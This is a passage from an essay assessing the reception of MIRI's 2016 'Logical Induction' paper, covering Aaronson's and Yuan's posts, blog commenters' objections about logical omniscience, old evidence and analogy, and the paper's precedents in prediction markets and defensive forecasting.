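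Aaronson warned that he could not do the work justice in a paragraph, and his summary does leave out the limit on the trader's risk. The limit matters because, without it, a reckless gambler's winnings can grow forever in some plausible world however good the prices are.

He called the paper "major" and "sophisticated" and hoped that mathematicians, logicians, theoretical computer scientists, AI researchers and economists would read it. He jokingly added to that list anyone who had wondered how a Bayesian could sleep after betting on Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The joke refers to coherence, which requires a Bayesian to give a conjecture probability 1 if it can be proved and 0 if it can be refuted.

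Aaronson praised the question and the seriousness of the attempt, but he did not single out a theorem, compare the method with earlier ones or mention AI safety. His praise carries some weight because he did not praise everything he listed. In the same post he wrote that a deep learning paper by Henry Lin and Max Tegmark seemed to him to restate a lot of standard material. He also doubted that its "no-flattening theorems" meant what they appeared to mean, because proving such theorems in his sense of the words would take a major breakthrough. When commenters asked about a claimed proof that two famous complexity classes are equal, he declined to spend time on it. But he gave no technical reason for trusting the logical induction paper, though he gave one for doubting Lin and Tegmark's.

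Aaronson's ties to MIRI were loose. In a comment on MIRI's October 2016 fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic named Gregory discounted the "buzz" about the paper because he thought the bloggers were former staff or already under MIRI's influence. Soares replied that he didn't think MIRI had ever worked with Aaronson, though they were on good terms, and Gregory apologised in case he had overstated the connection. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, Aaronson said he had been in contact with Eliezer Yudkowsky's readers since about 2006. He had also taught Paul Christiano, later one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, and written a paper with him on quantum money. Soares had guessed that someone of Aaronson's calibre would be a little excited by the April papers, but the October post is about the later paper, so it isn't evidence for or against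 that guess.

### Yuan's exposition and the hope about conjectures

Yuan wrote at greater length and more warmly. He was "excited about this circle of ideas" and wanted mathematicians to pay more attention to it. He argued in part that mathematicians already assign probabilities to facts that logic has settled. An untested number N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime by the prime number theorem, or about one in 230 for a number near 10^100. Someone who then notices that the number is odd should double the estimate to about one in 115, although the number has not changed. Yuan's more advanced example was the Cohen-Lenstra heuristics, which assign probabilities to statements about class numbers. A class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails in a number system.

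He also explained why the older theory of coherent probabilities cannot describe such guesses. A theorem he credited to Gaifman shows that a coherent set of probabilities amounts to a probability distribution over models, the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. The probability of a statement is the chance that it is true in a randomly drawn model. A coherent reasoner can therefore be unsure whether arithmetic is consistent, because the statement of its consistency is true in some models of the axioms and false in others. But a given digit of pi is the same in every model, so a coherent reasoner cannot be unsure about it.

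The same picture shows what is wrong with the usual account of learning, in which a reasoner learns by discarding models. Suppose a coherent reasoner believes the axioms of arithmetic. If it comes to believe that they are consistent, it discards the models in which that is false, and its probabilities change. If it only thinks for longer and proves a theorem, it has no models to discard, because the theorem already held in all of them, so its probabilities stay the same. Mathematicians do change their minds after finding proofs, and Yuan presented logical induction as a framework for that kind of change.

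His largest hope, which he called very speculative, was that the work might clarify the informal probabilistic arguments mathematicians use for and against hard conjectures. His example was Kent Boklan and John Conway's argument that there are no Fermat primes beyond those already known. Fermat numbers have the form 2^(2^n) + 1, and the only ones known to be prime are the first five (n = 0 to 4), which are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537.

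A crude version of the argument uses only the rule that a number N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime. The logarithm of the nth Fermat number is about 0.69 × 2^n, so the estimated chance is about 1/22 for n = 5, 1/44 for n = 6, 1/89 for n = 7, and so on. The terms halve each time and add up to about 0.09, so someone who had checked only the first five Fermat numbers would expect fewer than 0.1 further Fermat primes on average. Each time a calculation shows the next number to be composite, the remaining sum halves. Boklan and Conway argued more carefully, but nobody regards such reasoning as a proof. It treats fixed numbers as if they were random, and it is hard to say exactly why it deserves any trust.

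Logical induction gives part of an answer. If all later Fermat numbers are composite, a long enough calculation proves each case. The sentences "2^(2^n) + 1 is composite" are quick to write down, although the numbers soon become too long to write out. By Theorem 4.2.1, the probability the inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n therefore approaches 1. This holds whatever makes the numbers composite, so it does not justify the rule 1/ln N in particular. It also does not require the inductor to give a high probability to the general claim that no more Fermat primes exist. Yuan acknowledged that he was hoping for something beyond the paper's theorems.

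Yuan was closer to MIRI than Aaronson was. In his exchange with Gregory, Soares confirmed that Yuan had been an unpaid intern there in the summer of 2013, had attended three of its early research workshops and had sometimes tutored its staff for pay. Yuan did not mention this in his post. These ties are a reason to discount his enthusiasm somewhat, but much less of a reason to distrust his account of the mathematics, which readers of the Café could check against the paper.

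### What the Café's readers made of it

Yuan's post drew 25 comments, some from well-known mathematicians, but very few judged the paper. Jamie Vicary complained that Yuan had stopped "just before the fun bit" and asked how the algorithm works. Oscar Cunningham answered him the same day with an outline of the combined trader, the continuity rule and the role of Brouwer's theorem. He simplified a little, since the paper's algorithm only approximates the prices whose existence the theorem guarantees. Still, his answer shows that a reader outside the project could reconstruct the central argument within days of the paper's release. He did not say how important the result was.

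David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, and Mike Shulman discussed the paper's claims about mathematical belief. Corfield thought it had little to offer on the judgements that interested him most. Shulman wondered whether the algorithm could detect analogies between fields, but said he had not read how it works and had no basis to judge. Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, described a sense in which it could. Shulman found this interesting "at least philosophically" and took it as some indication that one could learn something about analogy from logical induction, though he doubted that many real analogies have the form Benson-Tilsen's answer required. Apart from Yuan and the paper's authors, no one in the thread was much more favourable than this.

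Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, did not assess the paper but pointed readers to a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to model logical uncertainty with a "Bayesian" kind of complexity theory. Its core notion is the pseudo-distribution, roughly an object that an observer with limited computing power can treat as a probability distribution even though no real distribution lies behind it. Tao added that nobody had much of a rigorous framework for this idea yet, whereas the "frequentist" side of complexity theory was far better developed. His comment is evidence that researchers elsewhere were working on the same problem and had not solved it, but not that he thought MIRI had.

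John Baez wrote that he had nothing to contribute "except a buzzphrase": bounded rationality, the study of decision-makers with limited time and ability to think. Economists use the idea to make their models more realistic. Baez suspected that it would also matter for a theory of probability in mathematics and for AI that does mathematics, so he suggested reading the economists' work. His comment offers advice to people working on the problem but no opinion of the paper.

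Soares replied that he was "pretty hopeful" that logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality. He asked which directions Baez would like to see pursued, and listed some open questions of his own. One was how a reasoner should choose which computations to run to get the information it needs without wasting time. Another concerned two copies of one program in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. If the program defects, we want to say that the players would have done better had it cooperated. But logic fixes the program's output, so a world in which it cooperated is impossible. Soares's comment is the last in the thread.

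Other early notices add little. *Logical Induction* appeared on 21 September in the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online series of research reports. This brought it to complexity theorists but was not peer review. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), a list of technology links, repeated one author's hopes for the framework without assessing them. In a post also called *Logical Induction*, the stock-market investor behind the Bayesian Investor Blog expected the result to become at least as famous as Judea Pearl's work on causality, the standard mathematical treatment of cause and effect, but was "somewhat skeptical" that it would do much for AI safety. He said he based the forecast on intuition.

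### Why it looked better than MIRI's earlier papers

Only weeks before, Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found MIRI's work unimpressive. The new paper met several of their complaints.

One difference was that the paper addressed a problem outsiders already recognized. MIRI often worked on questions that belonged to no established subfield, so it first had to persuade readers that a question was worth asking. Philosophers and statisticians had been arguing about logical omniscience since at least 1950, and Aaronson's readers brought it up without prompting from MIRI. "Logical Induction" also carefully connected its work with that history. A commenter on Aaronson's post who used the name gentzen praised the related work section for tracing both the historical predecessors and the recent literature. He admitted that he was "not really qualified to judge" and not even an amateur probabilist,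 but he had followed up the references. They led him to Frank Ramsey's essay on probability, parts of which he found wonderful, and back to the physicist E. T. Jaynes's probability textbook.

In gentzen's view, the MIRI authors had been more careful than Jaynes. Jaynes had said that the essence of Gödel's theorem was that proving a set of axioms consistent from those same axioms settles nothing, because contradictory axioms would prove it too. That is a good reason not to be impressed by such a proof, but Gödel showed something much stronger, that a consistent system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. He thought the MIRI paper correctly related Gödel's theorem to the question of whether a reasoner can trust itself. As an amateur, he assessed the paper's scholarship and not whether its main theorems are right, but his assessment does show that a reader with no special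 training could check the paper's use of its sources.

A larger difference was how the September paper justifies its list of desirable properties. An external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* had asked why its three conditions were the right ones, and that paper had no deeper principle from which to derive them. The September paper proves the corresponding conditions, along with its other properties, from a single criterion. A sceptic can still reject the criterion, but can no longer complain that the properties were chosen one by one to suit the algorithm. The criterion also has an independent motivation, since it is a weaker form of the old Dutch book test. Yuan called it "a surprisingly useful condition to require", because a reasoner who meets it has to notice any pattern that an efficient bookie could bet on.

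The September paper's mathematics was also harder than that of the April papers. In the same exchange with Gregory, Soares agreed that the April papers were "technically unimpressive" and said that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week. But he was impressed by how Garrabrant had arrived at the questions. Garrabrant began with AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and noticed that it fails at tasks that require it to reason about itself. He suspected that the missing ability had to do with learning mathematical facts, and split it into the two abilities that the April papers treat separately. Soares considered this separation a key insight behind the September paper.

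That history is plausible, but reviewers of the April papers had little chance of seeing the merit it describes. Gregory was unpersuaded. He thought that MIRI should have sent its best papers by academic standards, and that it was simpler to suppose the research was not very good than that experts had failed to understand it. This dispute mattered less for readers of the September paper, who could find both abilities in one algorithm and check the proof that it had them.

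How much logical induction improved on MIRI's earlier work depends partly on which papers it is compared with. Soares said that if he had been choosing for technical impressiveness, he might have sent Open Philanthropy two others. One was Critch's work on programs that cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by reasoning about each other's code. The other, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, shows how players in a game can each start with a set of hypotheses that includes the other's real strategy, and the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a leading venue, had accepted it. According to Soares, MIRI did submit the second paper, but Open Philanthropy decided not to review it because it did not meet other criteria. Logical induction was clearly a stronger result than the April papers, but none of the bloggers considered whether it was also stronger than these two.

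The remaining difference is in how the papers handle self-reference. The HOL paper, the best reviewed of the earlier batch, also dealt with it, but a consistent formal system that reasons about its own proofs cannot prove, for every statement, "if I can prove this, it is true". Fallenstein and Kumar worked around this limit with a stack of levels, each of which can trust only the ones below it. A logical inductor needs no stack because it relies on a weaker principle: "if I will later give this a high probability, it is probably true". Yuan considered the accuracy of an inductor's beliefs about its own beliefs one of the more remarkable parts of the logical induction paper.

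### Who ranked it first

The claim that logical induction was MIRI's best result came from MIRI. Before anyone outside could read the paper, MIRI's staff had told Open Philanthropy that the new work was more impressive than their earlier work. In its October newsletter, MIRI (2016) called the paper its "big announcement" and directed readers to the posts by Aaronson and Yuan. Three of the five authors were due to answer questions at a public session during MIRI's autumn fundraiser, so MIRI was promoting the result while asking for money.

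Soares was more measured about the paper's place in the research programme. He had set MIRI the "very ambitious" goal of developing, by 2020, a version of AIXI that is part of the world it reasons about. He called logical induction "a promising step in that direction" but said it was still unclear how far the framework could go.

None of the outsiders ranked the paper against MIRI's other work in these discussions. Aaronson used the word "major" without making a comparison, and Yuan did not discuss the institute's earlier work. The favourable opinion that later influenced a funder came from an anonymous machine-learning researcher, not from either blogger.

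### Aaronson in 2023

When Filan interviewed him, Aaronson had taken a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. They talked at length about what progress in the field would look like, but Aaronson did not mention logical induction. He said that over the years he had seen in MIRI's work a lot of philosophical reasoning from first principles, "almost a form of theology", and no clear progress. He did not mean this as an insult, since he thought the resemblance came with trying to imagine a being far more intelligent than oneself. He thought a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or experimental data, because researchers need something outside themselves to show them when they are wrong. He said AI alignment had gone for decades without either.

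This is hard to reconcile with Aaronson's 2016 post if he saw the paper as a contribution to AI safety, because it contains a precise definition and many theorems. It is consistent with the post if he admired the paper as an answer to a question about probability and mathematics. The post supports that reading, since in it he recommended the paper to economists and logicians and never mentioned safety. He may also not have thought of the paper when he spoke to Filan. Filan didn't ask about it, and Aaronson's remarks covered many years of work by many people, so his silence is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

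Aaronson returned to Yuan's speculative hope. Christiano's group, the Alignment Research Center, was trying to formalise heuristic arguments, the kind of reasoning that Boklan and Conway had applied to Fermat primes. Aaronson had read the group's drafts and thought they read almost like calls for other researchers to join in, because the group had not yet defined the concepts it wanted. Christiano had always seen a stronger link with AI alignment than Aaronson had. But Aaronson said that formalising heuristic arguments in number theory would be "an awesome question" even if it had nothing to do with AI, and he spoke of it as unsolved.

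## Objections to the problem and to the account of mathematical judgement

Two commenters on the same blogs raised more fundamental objections than those about the algorithm's speed, though neither disputed the paper's theorems. Matt Leifer, a physicist who commented on Aaronson's post, denied that logical omniscience had ever been a real problem. David Corfield, who commented on Yuan's, took the problem seriously but thought the paper explained little about how mathematicians come to trust a conjecture.

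### Leifer: a problem that never existed

Leifer began with the usual Dutch book argument, which forbids any bet against a theorem, even if nobody has found the proof yet. But mathematicians make bets of this kind all the time. Someone who spends a career looking for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved claim about the primes, may be betting against a theorem. Leifer thought the argument had been misread, and his own version runs as follows:

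1. A Dutch book argument condemns an agent only for accepting a bet that the agent *believes* is a sure loss.
2. The agent therefore has to give probability 1 only to what it is certain of, whether or not that is true.
3. A mathematician who has seen no proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not certain of it, and can bet on it either way without being irrational.
4. So rationality never required omniscience, and the paper solves a pseudo-problem.

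He defended the first step by asking why truths an agent doesn't know should affect whether it is rational. He also accepted the converse. In his view, a Christian who is certain that God exists must give that claim probability 1 and be willing to stake their life on it, even if the claim is false.

Leifer admitted that his reading damages the standard mathematics. Normally, if two claims exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. On his reading, this rule holds only if the agent believes that the claims exclude each other. He thought this an advantage. Suppose you bet on the colour of the next car to come round the corner, and give red a probability of 0.3 and green 0.1. If you think no car can be both, you have to give "red or green" 0.4. Then a red car with green racing stripes appears. Your bets were rational given what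 you believed, but you chose the wrong logical structure for the situation. Leifer thought every use of probability carries this risk, including in mathematics, where people disagree about which formal system is right. He would therefore attach probabilities to statements in ordinary language, and he regarded the laws of logic as basically empirical.

The car example supports the first step well. It is less helpful with a distant digit of pi, because there the agent lacks computing time, and nothing like the passing car will correct that. Leifer's reading allows the agent to give "the digit is a 7" a probability of one tenth, but it also allows nine tenths. Leifer's points about Dutch books, even if they are all correct, don't explain why one tenth is the better answer. *Logical Induction* makes the same complaint about earlier proposals that relax coherence until someone finds a proof, since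 they leave open what the probabilities should be in the meantime.

Leifer would probably have said that no answer binds everyone, because he wrote as a subjective Bayesian, for whom no situation obliges all rational agents to reason inductively. On this view, a theory can only identify which beliefs commit an agent to doing so. In the classic case, a person's beliefs about a series of coin tosses are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the results makes no difference to their probability. Bruno de Finetti proved that someone with such beliefs about an endless series reasons as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias, and will therefore learn from the observed frequency unless they were certain of the bias at the start. For example, someone who starts by treating every bias as equally likely and then sees seven heads in ten tosses will give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. Leifer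 read the paper as "a kind of counterpart" to this theorem. On his reading, the paper describes a structure of belief that leads to inductive reasoning about mathematics, but does not show that anyone must have it.

This is a fair description of the paper's theorems about the properties of logical inductors, which assume that the prices meet the criterion. But exchangeability is a property of the agent's beliefs alone. If a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, a person with exchangeable beliefs will keep predicting roughly 50 percent forever. The logical induction criterion, by contrast, compares the prices with what the deductive process publishes, so an inductor that missed an equally simple pattern in a list of theorems and refutable sentences would lose unlimited money to some trader.

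### The reply, and a reasoner who never checks a proof

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the paper, replied in the same thread and agreed on many points, including that a reasoner should use intermediate probabilities for facts that logic has already settled. But he thought the problem of omniscience was computational. If a reasoner is certain of the axioms, and its probabilities respect "and", "or" and "not", then no program can compute its beliefs. For arithmetic, the reasoner would have to give probability 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one, and logicians have shown that no program can sort sentences in this way. Any reasoner that runs on a computer must therefore break one of these rules, however one interprets the Dutch book argument.

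A commenter called Corey pointed out that arguments that don't involve bets also lead to logical omniscience. By Cox's theorem, roughly, anyone who extends propositional logic to numerical degrees of plausibility and accepts a few reasonable-looking conditions ends up with probability theory, and so with omniscience. Leifer could presumably make the same change here as he did for bets, and apply the conditions only to logical relations that the agent has noticed. The theorem therefore does not refute him, but his repair has to cover more than bets.

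Benson-Tilsen mainly objected that Leifer's requirement is too weak, because it penalises a reasoner only for beliefs that clash with facts the reasoner already knows, and so gives no incentive to discover new ones. Ian Hacking had proposed a similar requirement in 1967, and the philosopher Ellery Eells had criticised it in 1990. Benson-Tilsen presented the paper's criterion, which requires only that efficient bookies can't exploit the reasoner, as a less radical way to weaken the Dutch book test.

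To test this reply, imagine a reasoner who gives every sentence of arithmetic a probability of one half and never reads a proof. A public database publishes one new theorem a day. A trader who reads the database buys one share in each new theorem from her for 50 cents, and every share is worth a dollar. After 1,000 days the trader has made $500 at no risk. She did nothing wrong by Leifer's standard on any of those days, since she never believed that a sale was a sure loss. She also doesn't have to learn from her losses, because Leifer considers induction optional. But she fails by the paper's standard, and Benson-Tilsen is right that the two requirements differ and that his gives her a reason to pay attention to proofs.

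The logical induction criterion gives a reasoner an incentive to eventually use proofs that something else supplies, but no reason to look for proofs. The criterion is relative to a deductive process, and it does not require the reasoner to run one. If the database of proofs stays empty forever, the paper's construction still yields a logical inductor, but nothing makes that inductor learn any arithmetic beyond the simple rules for "and", "or" and "not". And since the criterion allows any finite number of bad days, the reasoner could ignore the database for a million days and still qualify.

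Benson-Tilsen conceded that the criterion did not seem "particularly Bayesian". He hoped that someone would eventually solve the problem inside ordinary probability theory, perhaps by starting with easily computed probabilities and updating them on the results of harder computations. He partly agreed with Leifer about whether logic is empirical, and said he was still confused. He did not concede the point about induction, arguing that mathematics has a fixed standard, namely which statements are provable and which are refutable, while empirical matters need not have one correct set of starting beliefs by which to judge everybody. Leifer did not answer him in the thread.

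### Philosophers on logical ignorance

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has since given a careful answer to the charge that Hacking's requirement excuses laziness. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020), he defends and extends Hacking's approach. He does not cite the logical induction paper, so his article is not an assessment of it, but he works on the same problem and his answer bears directly on Benson-Tilsen's reply.

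Hacking's central notion is personal possibility. A world is personally possible for you if nothing you have seen, proved or thought through has ruled it out. Your probabilities are irrational if they commit you to bets that together lose money in every such world. Pettigrew gives an example with three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B". If you haven't noticed this, all eight combinations of true and false are personally possible for you, and any probabilities are allowed, even a lower one for C than for A. Once you notice, only four combinations remain, so C must be at least as probable as A and as B, and no more probable than the two added together. If you then learn that A and B exclude each other, three combinations remain and C's probability must equal the sum. This example makes precise what Leifer said about red and green cars.

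The logical induction paper uses a similar picture, in which the plausible worlds become fewer as the deductive process publishes more, and bets are judged by their results in the worlds that remain. But Pettigrew's test for probabilities at a given time depends only on the worlds open at that time, while the paper's criterion also limits what traders can win over time. That extra requirement forces the probability that a distant digit is 7 towards one tenth if the digits are hard to predict, whereas Pettigrew's norm permits one tenth but does not require it.

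Pettigrew calls the worry about laziness the problem of "logical sloth", and answers it with a theorem by I. J. Good that Hacking had already used this way. According to the theorem, you should never expect free information to make your decisions worse, and you should expect it to improve them if it might change your mind. Suppose you give a statement a probability of one half, and someone offers you an even bet of $10 that it is true. Your expected gain is zero if you bet without checking, and $5 if you check first and bet only if the statement is true. You should therefore check if the effort costs you less than $5. On this account, a logic teacher who doubts a simple law is irrational, because deriving it takes the teacher almost no effort, but a first-year student who doubts it may not be. Pettigrew adds a version of the theorem in which the gain is in the accuracy of your beliefs, so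 the argument does not depend on having money at stake.

This answers much of Eells's complaint against Hacking. The reasoner who gave everything a probability of one half would usually expect to gain from a proof that takes little effort to read, so Hacking's followers can criticise her for not reading it. They have a harder time criticising a dogmatic reasoner who is certain of a falsehood she has never tested. She expects to gain nothing by testing it, so if testing it takes any effort, she is excused from doing so. Personal possibility does not prevent this, because it allows her to be certain of something even while worlds in which it is false remain possible for her. The paper's criterion does rule her out, because once the process has refuted the sentence, a trader can sell her a worthless share for a dollar every day. But the criterion doesn't determine when a proof is worth the effort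 of finding, and Pettigrew's account is better for that.

He still requires ideal agents to be logically omniscient. A being that could reason instantly and without effort would have no excuse for ignorance of logic, although it might still have to work to get empirical evidence.

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, sets out an argument that rationality requires logical omniscience. Some deduction systems reach every consequence of first-order logic using only simple steps, so if rationality requires each simple step, a perfectly rational person must reach all of the consequences. He also worries that a norm like Hacking's is empty, since any proposition might be false for all that somebody knows. Pettigrew replies that the norm still binds each person individually. He has derived some laws of logic so many times that it would be irrational for him to doubt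 them, even if nobody else has to be certain of them.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent an agent by a family of sets of probabilities, each for a different kind of choice, rather than by a single set. "Obvious" logical information becomes available in batches as the agent's attention shifts. Outside philosophy, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, object that the dominant theories of rational choice assume an agent can carry out every relevant computation. Their paper is not an independent assessment of logical induction, because Demski is a MIRI researcher whose earlier program was a forerunner of it.

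All of these writers treat omniscience as a difficulty that needs work, which counts somewhat against calling it a "pseudo-problem". But Pettigrew's solution is very close to Leifer's reading of the Dutch book argument, so part of the disagreement may be about whether to call that reading a solution or a reason why no solution was needed.

### Corfield: where confidence in a conjecture comes from

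Corfield had written about probability in mathematics long before the paper appeared, in a chapter of his book *Towards a Philosophy of Real Mathematics*. He recalled that in 2003 many people were sceptical of the idea, though mathematicians often talk about their beliefs growing stronger or weaker.

One of Corfield's examples was the Poincaré conjecture, which says that a closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point must be a three-dimensional sphere. The mathematician John Morgan wrote in 2004 that experts had reached no consensus about it until William Thurston included it in a much broader conjecture and found evidence for the broader one. The evidence had no direct bearing on Poincaré's case, but experts became confident of both. Morgan called this paradoxical, but Corfield considered it ordinary reasoning with degrees of belief. If the broader conjecture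 implies the narrower one, someone who becomes 80 percent confident of the first must be at least 80 percent confident of the second.

Corfield cared most about cases in which no broader theory exists yet. He took from George Pólya the rule that if A is analogous to B, and A turns out to be true, then B becomes more likely. Pólya supposed that the mathematician senses a common ground, an unknown claim that would imply both. Leonhard Euler's sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … shows what this can look like. A polynomial that equals 1 at zero is a product of factors, one for each root. The function sin(x)/x also equals 1 at zero, and its roots are ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on, so Euler treated it like a polynomial and wrote

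sin(x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

Multiplying out Euler's product for sin(x)/x gives −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π² as the coefficient of x². In the usual series for sin(x)/x, that coefficient is −1/6, so the sum must be π²/6, which is correct. But sin(x)/x is not a polynomial, and Karl Weierstrass's theorem, which justifies the factorisation, belongs to a framework that Euler did not have. Corfield asked why Euler trusted the resemblance between sin(x)/x and a polynomial.

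Corfield thought the paper promised "very little on this front" and pointed to its stated limitation that nobody can direct the algorithm towards a chosen claim. Mike Shulman did not see the connection. He thought the limitation, if fundamental, would instead suggest that mathematical truth is "nonlocal" and that nobody can tell in advance which statements bear on each other. He thought this would be interesting, since apparently unrelated fields so often turn out to overlap. Corfield answered that truth certainly would look nonlocal in plain first-order logic, but that a better-chosen language might bring related statements closer together.

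*Logical Induction* gives some support to Corfield's remark about language. When connected to a theorem prover, the algorithm receives only reports such as "#92305 or #19666 is true", where the numbers stand for basic sentences. The authors thought it remarkable that accurate beliefs about all of arithmetic could come from these reports alone. The traders can use any pattern that an efficient program can detect in the sentences and their prices, but they aren't given any information about which sentences belong to the same subject.

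Benson-Tilsen replied that an inductor does detect analogies of a certain kind. Suppose an efficient method writes down two lists of sentences, one about each of two kinds of mathematical object. The sentences are hard to decide, but the nth sentences of the two lists are usually both true or both false. Suppose the pairs agree 95 percent of the time, and the inductor keeps pricing the first sentence at 70 cents and the second at 40. A trader sells the first and buys the second, and takes in 30 cents. If the two sentences agree, the shares cancel out and the trader keeps the 30 cents. If they disagree, the trader loses 70 cents at worst. The average gain is at least

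0.95 × 0.30 − 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.25,

so this gap cannot last. The prices have to come together, except where a difference between them helps to predict which pairs disagree.

Shulman doubted that many real analogies come as two efficient lists that match item by item, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. Another commenter, Ronnie Brown, gave an example that shows why. He used to tell school pupils about the analogy between prime numbers and prime knots, which are knots that cannot be made by joining simpler ones. He stressed that the analogy is between ways of combining things, since joining knots resembles multiplying numbers. A mathematician can use it to guess what a theorem about knots might say, but because it does not pair each knot with a number, a trader has no second list of truth values to compare.

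Benson-Tilsen also made a bolder argument. If mathematicians make creative leaps by a mental procedure that keeps producing accurate judgements before anyone has a proof, then some efficient program presumably uses that procedure to trade, so the inductor's probabilities must become at least as accurate as the mathematicians'. This does follow for long lists of questions if such a program exists. But it shows only that the inductor will eventually match someone who is good at drawing analogies, without explaining what makes an analogy good. It also doesn't help much with a single famous conjecture, because the criterion guarantees nothing about the probability of one sentence on any particular day.

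Yuan thought that how people use analogy was probably a question for cognitive science, whereas "Logical Induction" is about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power *ought* to reason. Once we can answer both questions, he argued, we can compare people with the ideal. This is a good defence if Corfield wanted a description of how mathematicians think, but he had asked what gives a mathematician a *reasoned* degree of belief, which is also a question about the ideal. If Euler was right to trust his factorisation before Weierstrass justified it, a complete theory of good reasoning should explain why.

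### Old evidence

The same thread discussed a puzzle about science on which Corfield thought mathematics could help. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly in a way Newton's theory could not explain. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the shift, and physicists took this as strong support. Bayes' theorem seems to say that they should not have. If e is evidence that you already believe with probability 1, and T is a new theory that implies e, then

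P(T | e) = P(e | T) × P(T) / P(e) = 1 × P(T) / 1 = P(T).

The old evidence makes no difference. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

Corfield explained his answer with an example from school geometry. Suppose you have worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, given its height h and the radii R and r of its two circular ends. The correct formula is π(R + r)√(h² + (R − r)²), but you are not sure yours is right. You set R equal to r and get 2πrh, the correct area for the curved surface of a cylinder, so you are now, say, 50 percent confident. A friend then points out that setting h to zero gives π(R² − r²), the area of a flat ring, or annulus. You become more confident, even though you already knew the area of an annulus.

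Let F be "the formula is correct" and A be "the formula gives the right answer for the annulus". A correct formula must pass the test, so the probability of F and A together is 0.5. Corfield put the probability that the formula is wrong and still passes at 0.1. Your new confidence is then

P(F | A) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83.

The area of the annulus is old evidence, but you have only just learned that your formula yields it. How much your confidence rises depends on how easily a wrong formula could pass. If half the wrong formulas would have passed, the 0.1 becomes 0.25 and your confidence rises only to about 67 percent.

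A logically omniscient reasoner would have known A as soon as it wrote the formula down, so its confidence could not rise in this way. Mark Meckes suggested that conditional probability models a scientist's beliefs poorly. Shulman agreed but said that someone still had to explain why, and he thought the consensus was that conditional probability assumes omniscience. Yuan agreed that the two problems are the same.

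Corfield mentioned the philosopher Daniel Garber's proposal to update on the fact that T implies e, but he preferred to update on the looser discovery that T accounts well for e, because scientific explanations are not always strict deductions. He was less keen on the proposal that scientists pretend they had never known e, because it is hard to remove a fact from one's knowledge after so many years.

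Pettigrew explains why Garber needs the scientist to have a separate probability for "T implies e". Suppose she has probabilities only for the theory T and the evidence e, and is certain of e. Learning that T implies e rules out the case in which T is true and e is false, but she already gave that case probability 0, so her probabilities don't change. If she also has a probability for "T implies e", she can give some probability to cases in which T does not imply e, and ruling those out can raise her confidence in T. Corfield's A has the same role in the annulus example.

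A logical inductor can be in the position of Corfield's student, since it may give a sentence like A a probability below 1 until the process settles it. *Logical Induction* nevertheless claims to solve the problem only in the "weak sense" that an inductor gets better over time at finding patterns in what it has already seen. Its authors thought that a strong solution would also have to explain how to devise new scientific theories. Their algorithm's nearest equivalent to a theory is a trader, and it finds traders by "sheer brute force", running through every efficient way of detecting a pattern.

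## Whether the result was new, difficult and useful

Aaronson recommended the paper without comparing its method with older ones, and Yuan compared it mainly with Gaifman's theory of coherence. Much of the construction had precedents, and the paper's review of related work omits one of the closest.

### Borrowed ideas

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and his co-authors credit most of the earlier work they drew on. They trace the idea of assigning probabilities to logical sentences back to Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Gaifman in 1964, and they adopted the framework of Demski's 2012 program. The idea of considering only polynomial-time traders draws partly on a 2013 essay in which Aaronson argued that philosophers should care about computational complexity.

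The general plan comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 described an ideal predictor that uses every computable hypothesis about a stream of data. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight at the start, then shifts weight towards those that predict well. No program can carry out this method exactly. Garrabrant and his co-authors call their algorithm a Solomonoff-style approach to logical uncertainty.

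Garrabrant and his co-authors cite Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock for the use of a market. In 2012 those three studied prediction markets made up of Kelly bettors. A Kelly bettor divides all his money between the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities he gives them. Suppose two such bettors have $50 each, and one gives an event a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.4. The price at which their bets balance is 0.60. If the event happens, the first bettor ends up with 50 × 0.8/0.6 ≈ $66.67 and the second with $33.33. The first now has twice as much influence as the second on the next price, and Bayes' theorem would shift the weights of two equally likely hypotheses in the same way. Garrabrant and his co-authors see their result as extending this idea to every sentence of a formal language.

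### Defensive forecasting

The related-work section does not mention defensive forecasting, a technique that used a very similar argument about prices by 2007. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer treat prediction as a game. In each round, Forecaster announces a probability p that the next outcome will be 1 rather than 0. Skeptic tries to show that the forecasts are bad by buying s shares at price p, or selling if s is negative. Reality then reveals the outcome y, and Skeptic gains s × (y − p).

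Suppose Forecaster knows Skeptic's strategy, and s varies continuously with p. Forecaster then has a simple defence:

1. If Skeptic would buy nothing at some price, announce that price.
2. If Skeptic would buy at every price, announce 1. He pays a dollar for a share that is worth at most a dollar.
3. If Skeptic would sell at every price, announce 0. He gives shares away for nothing.

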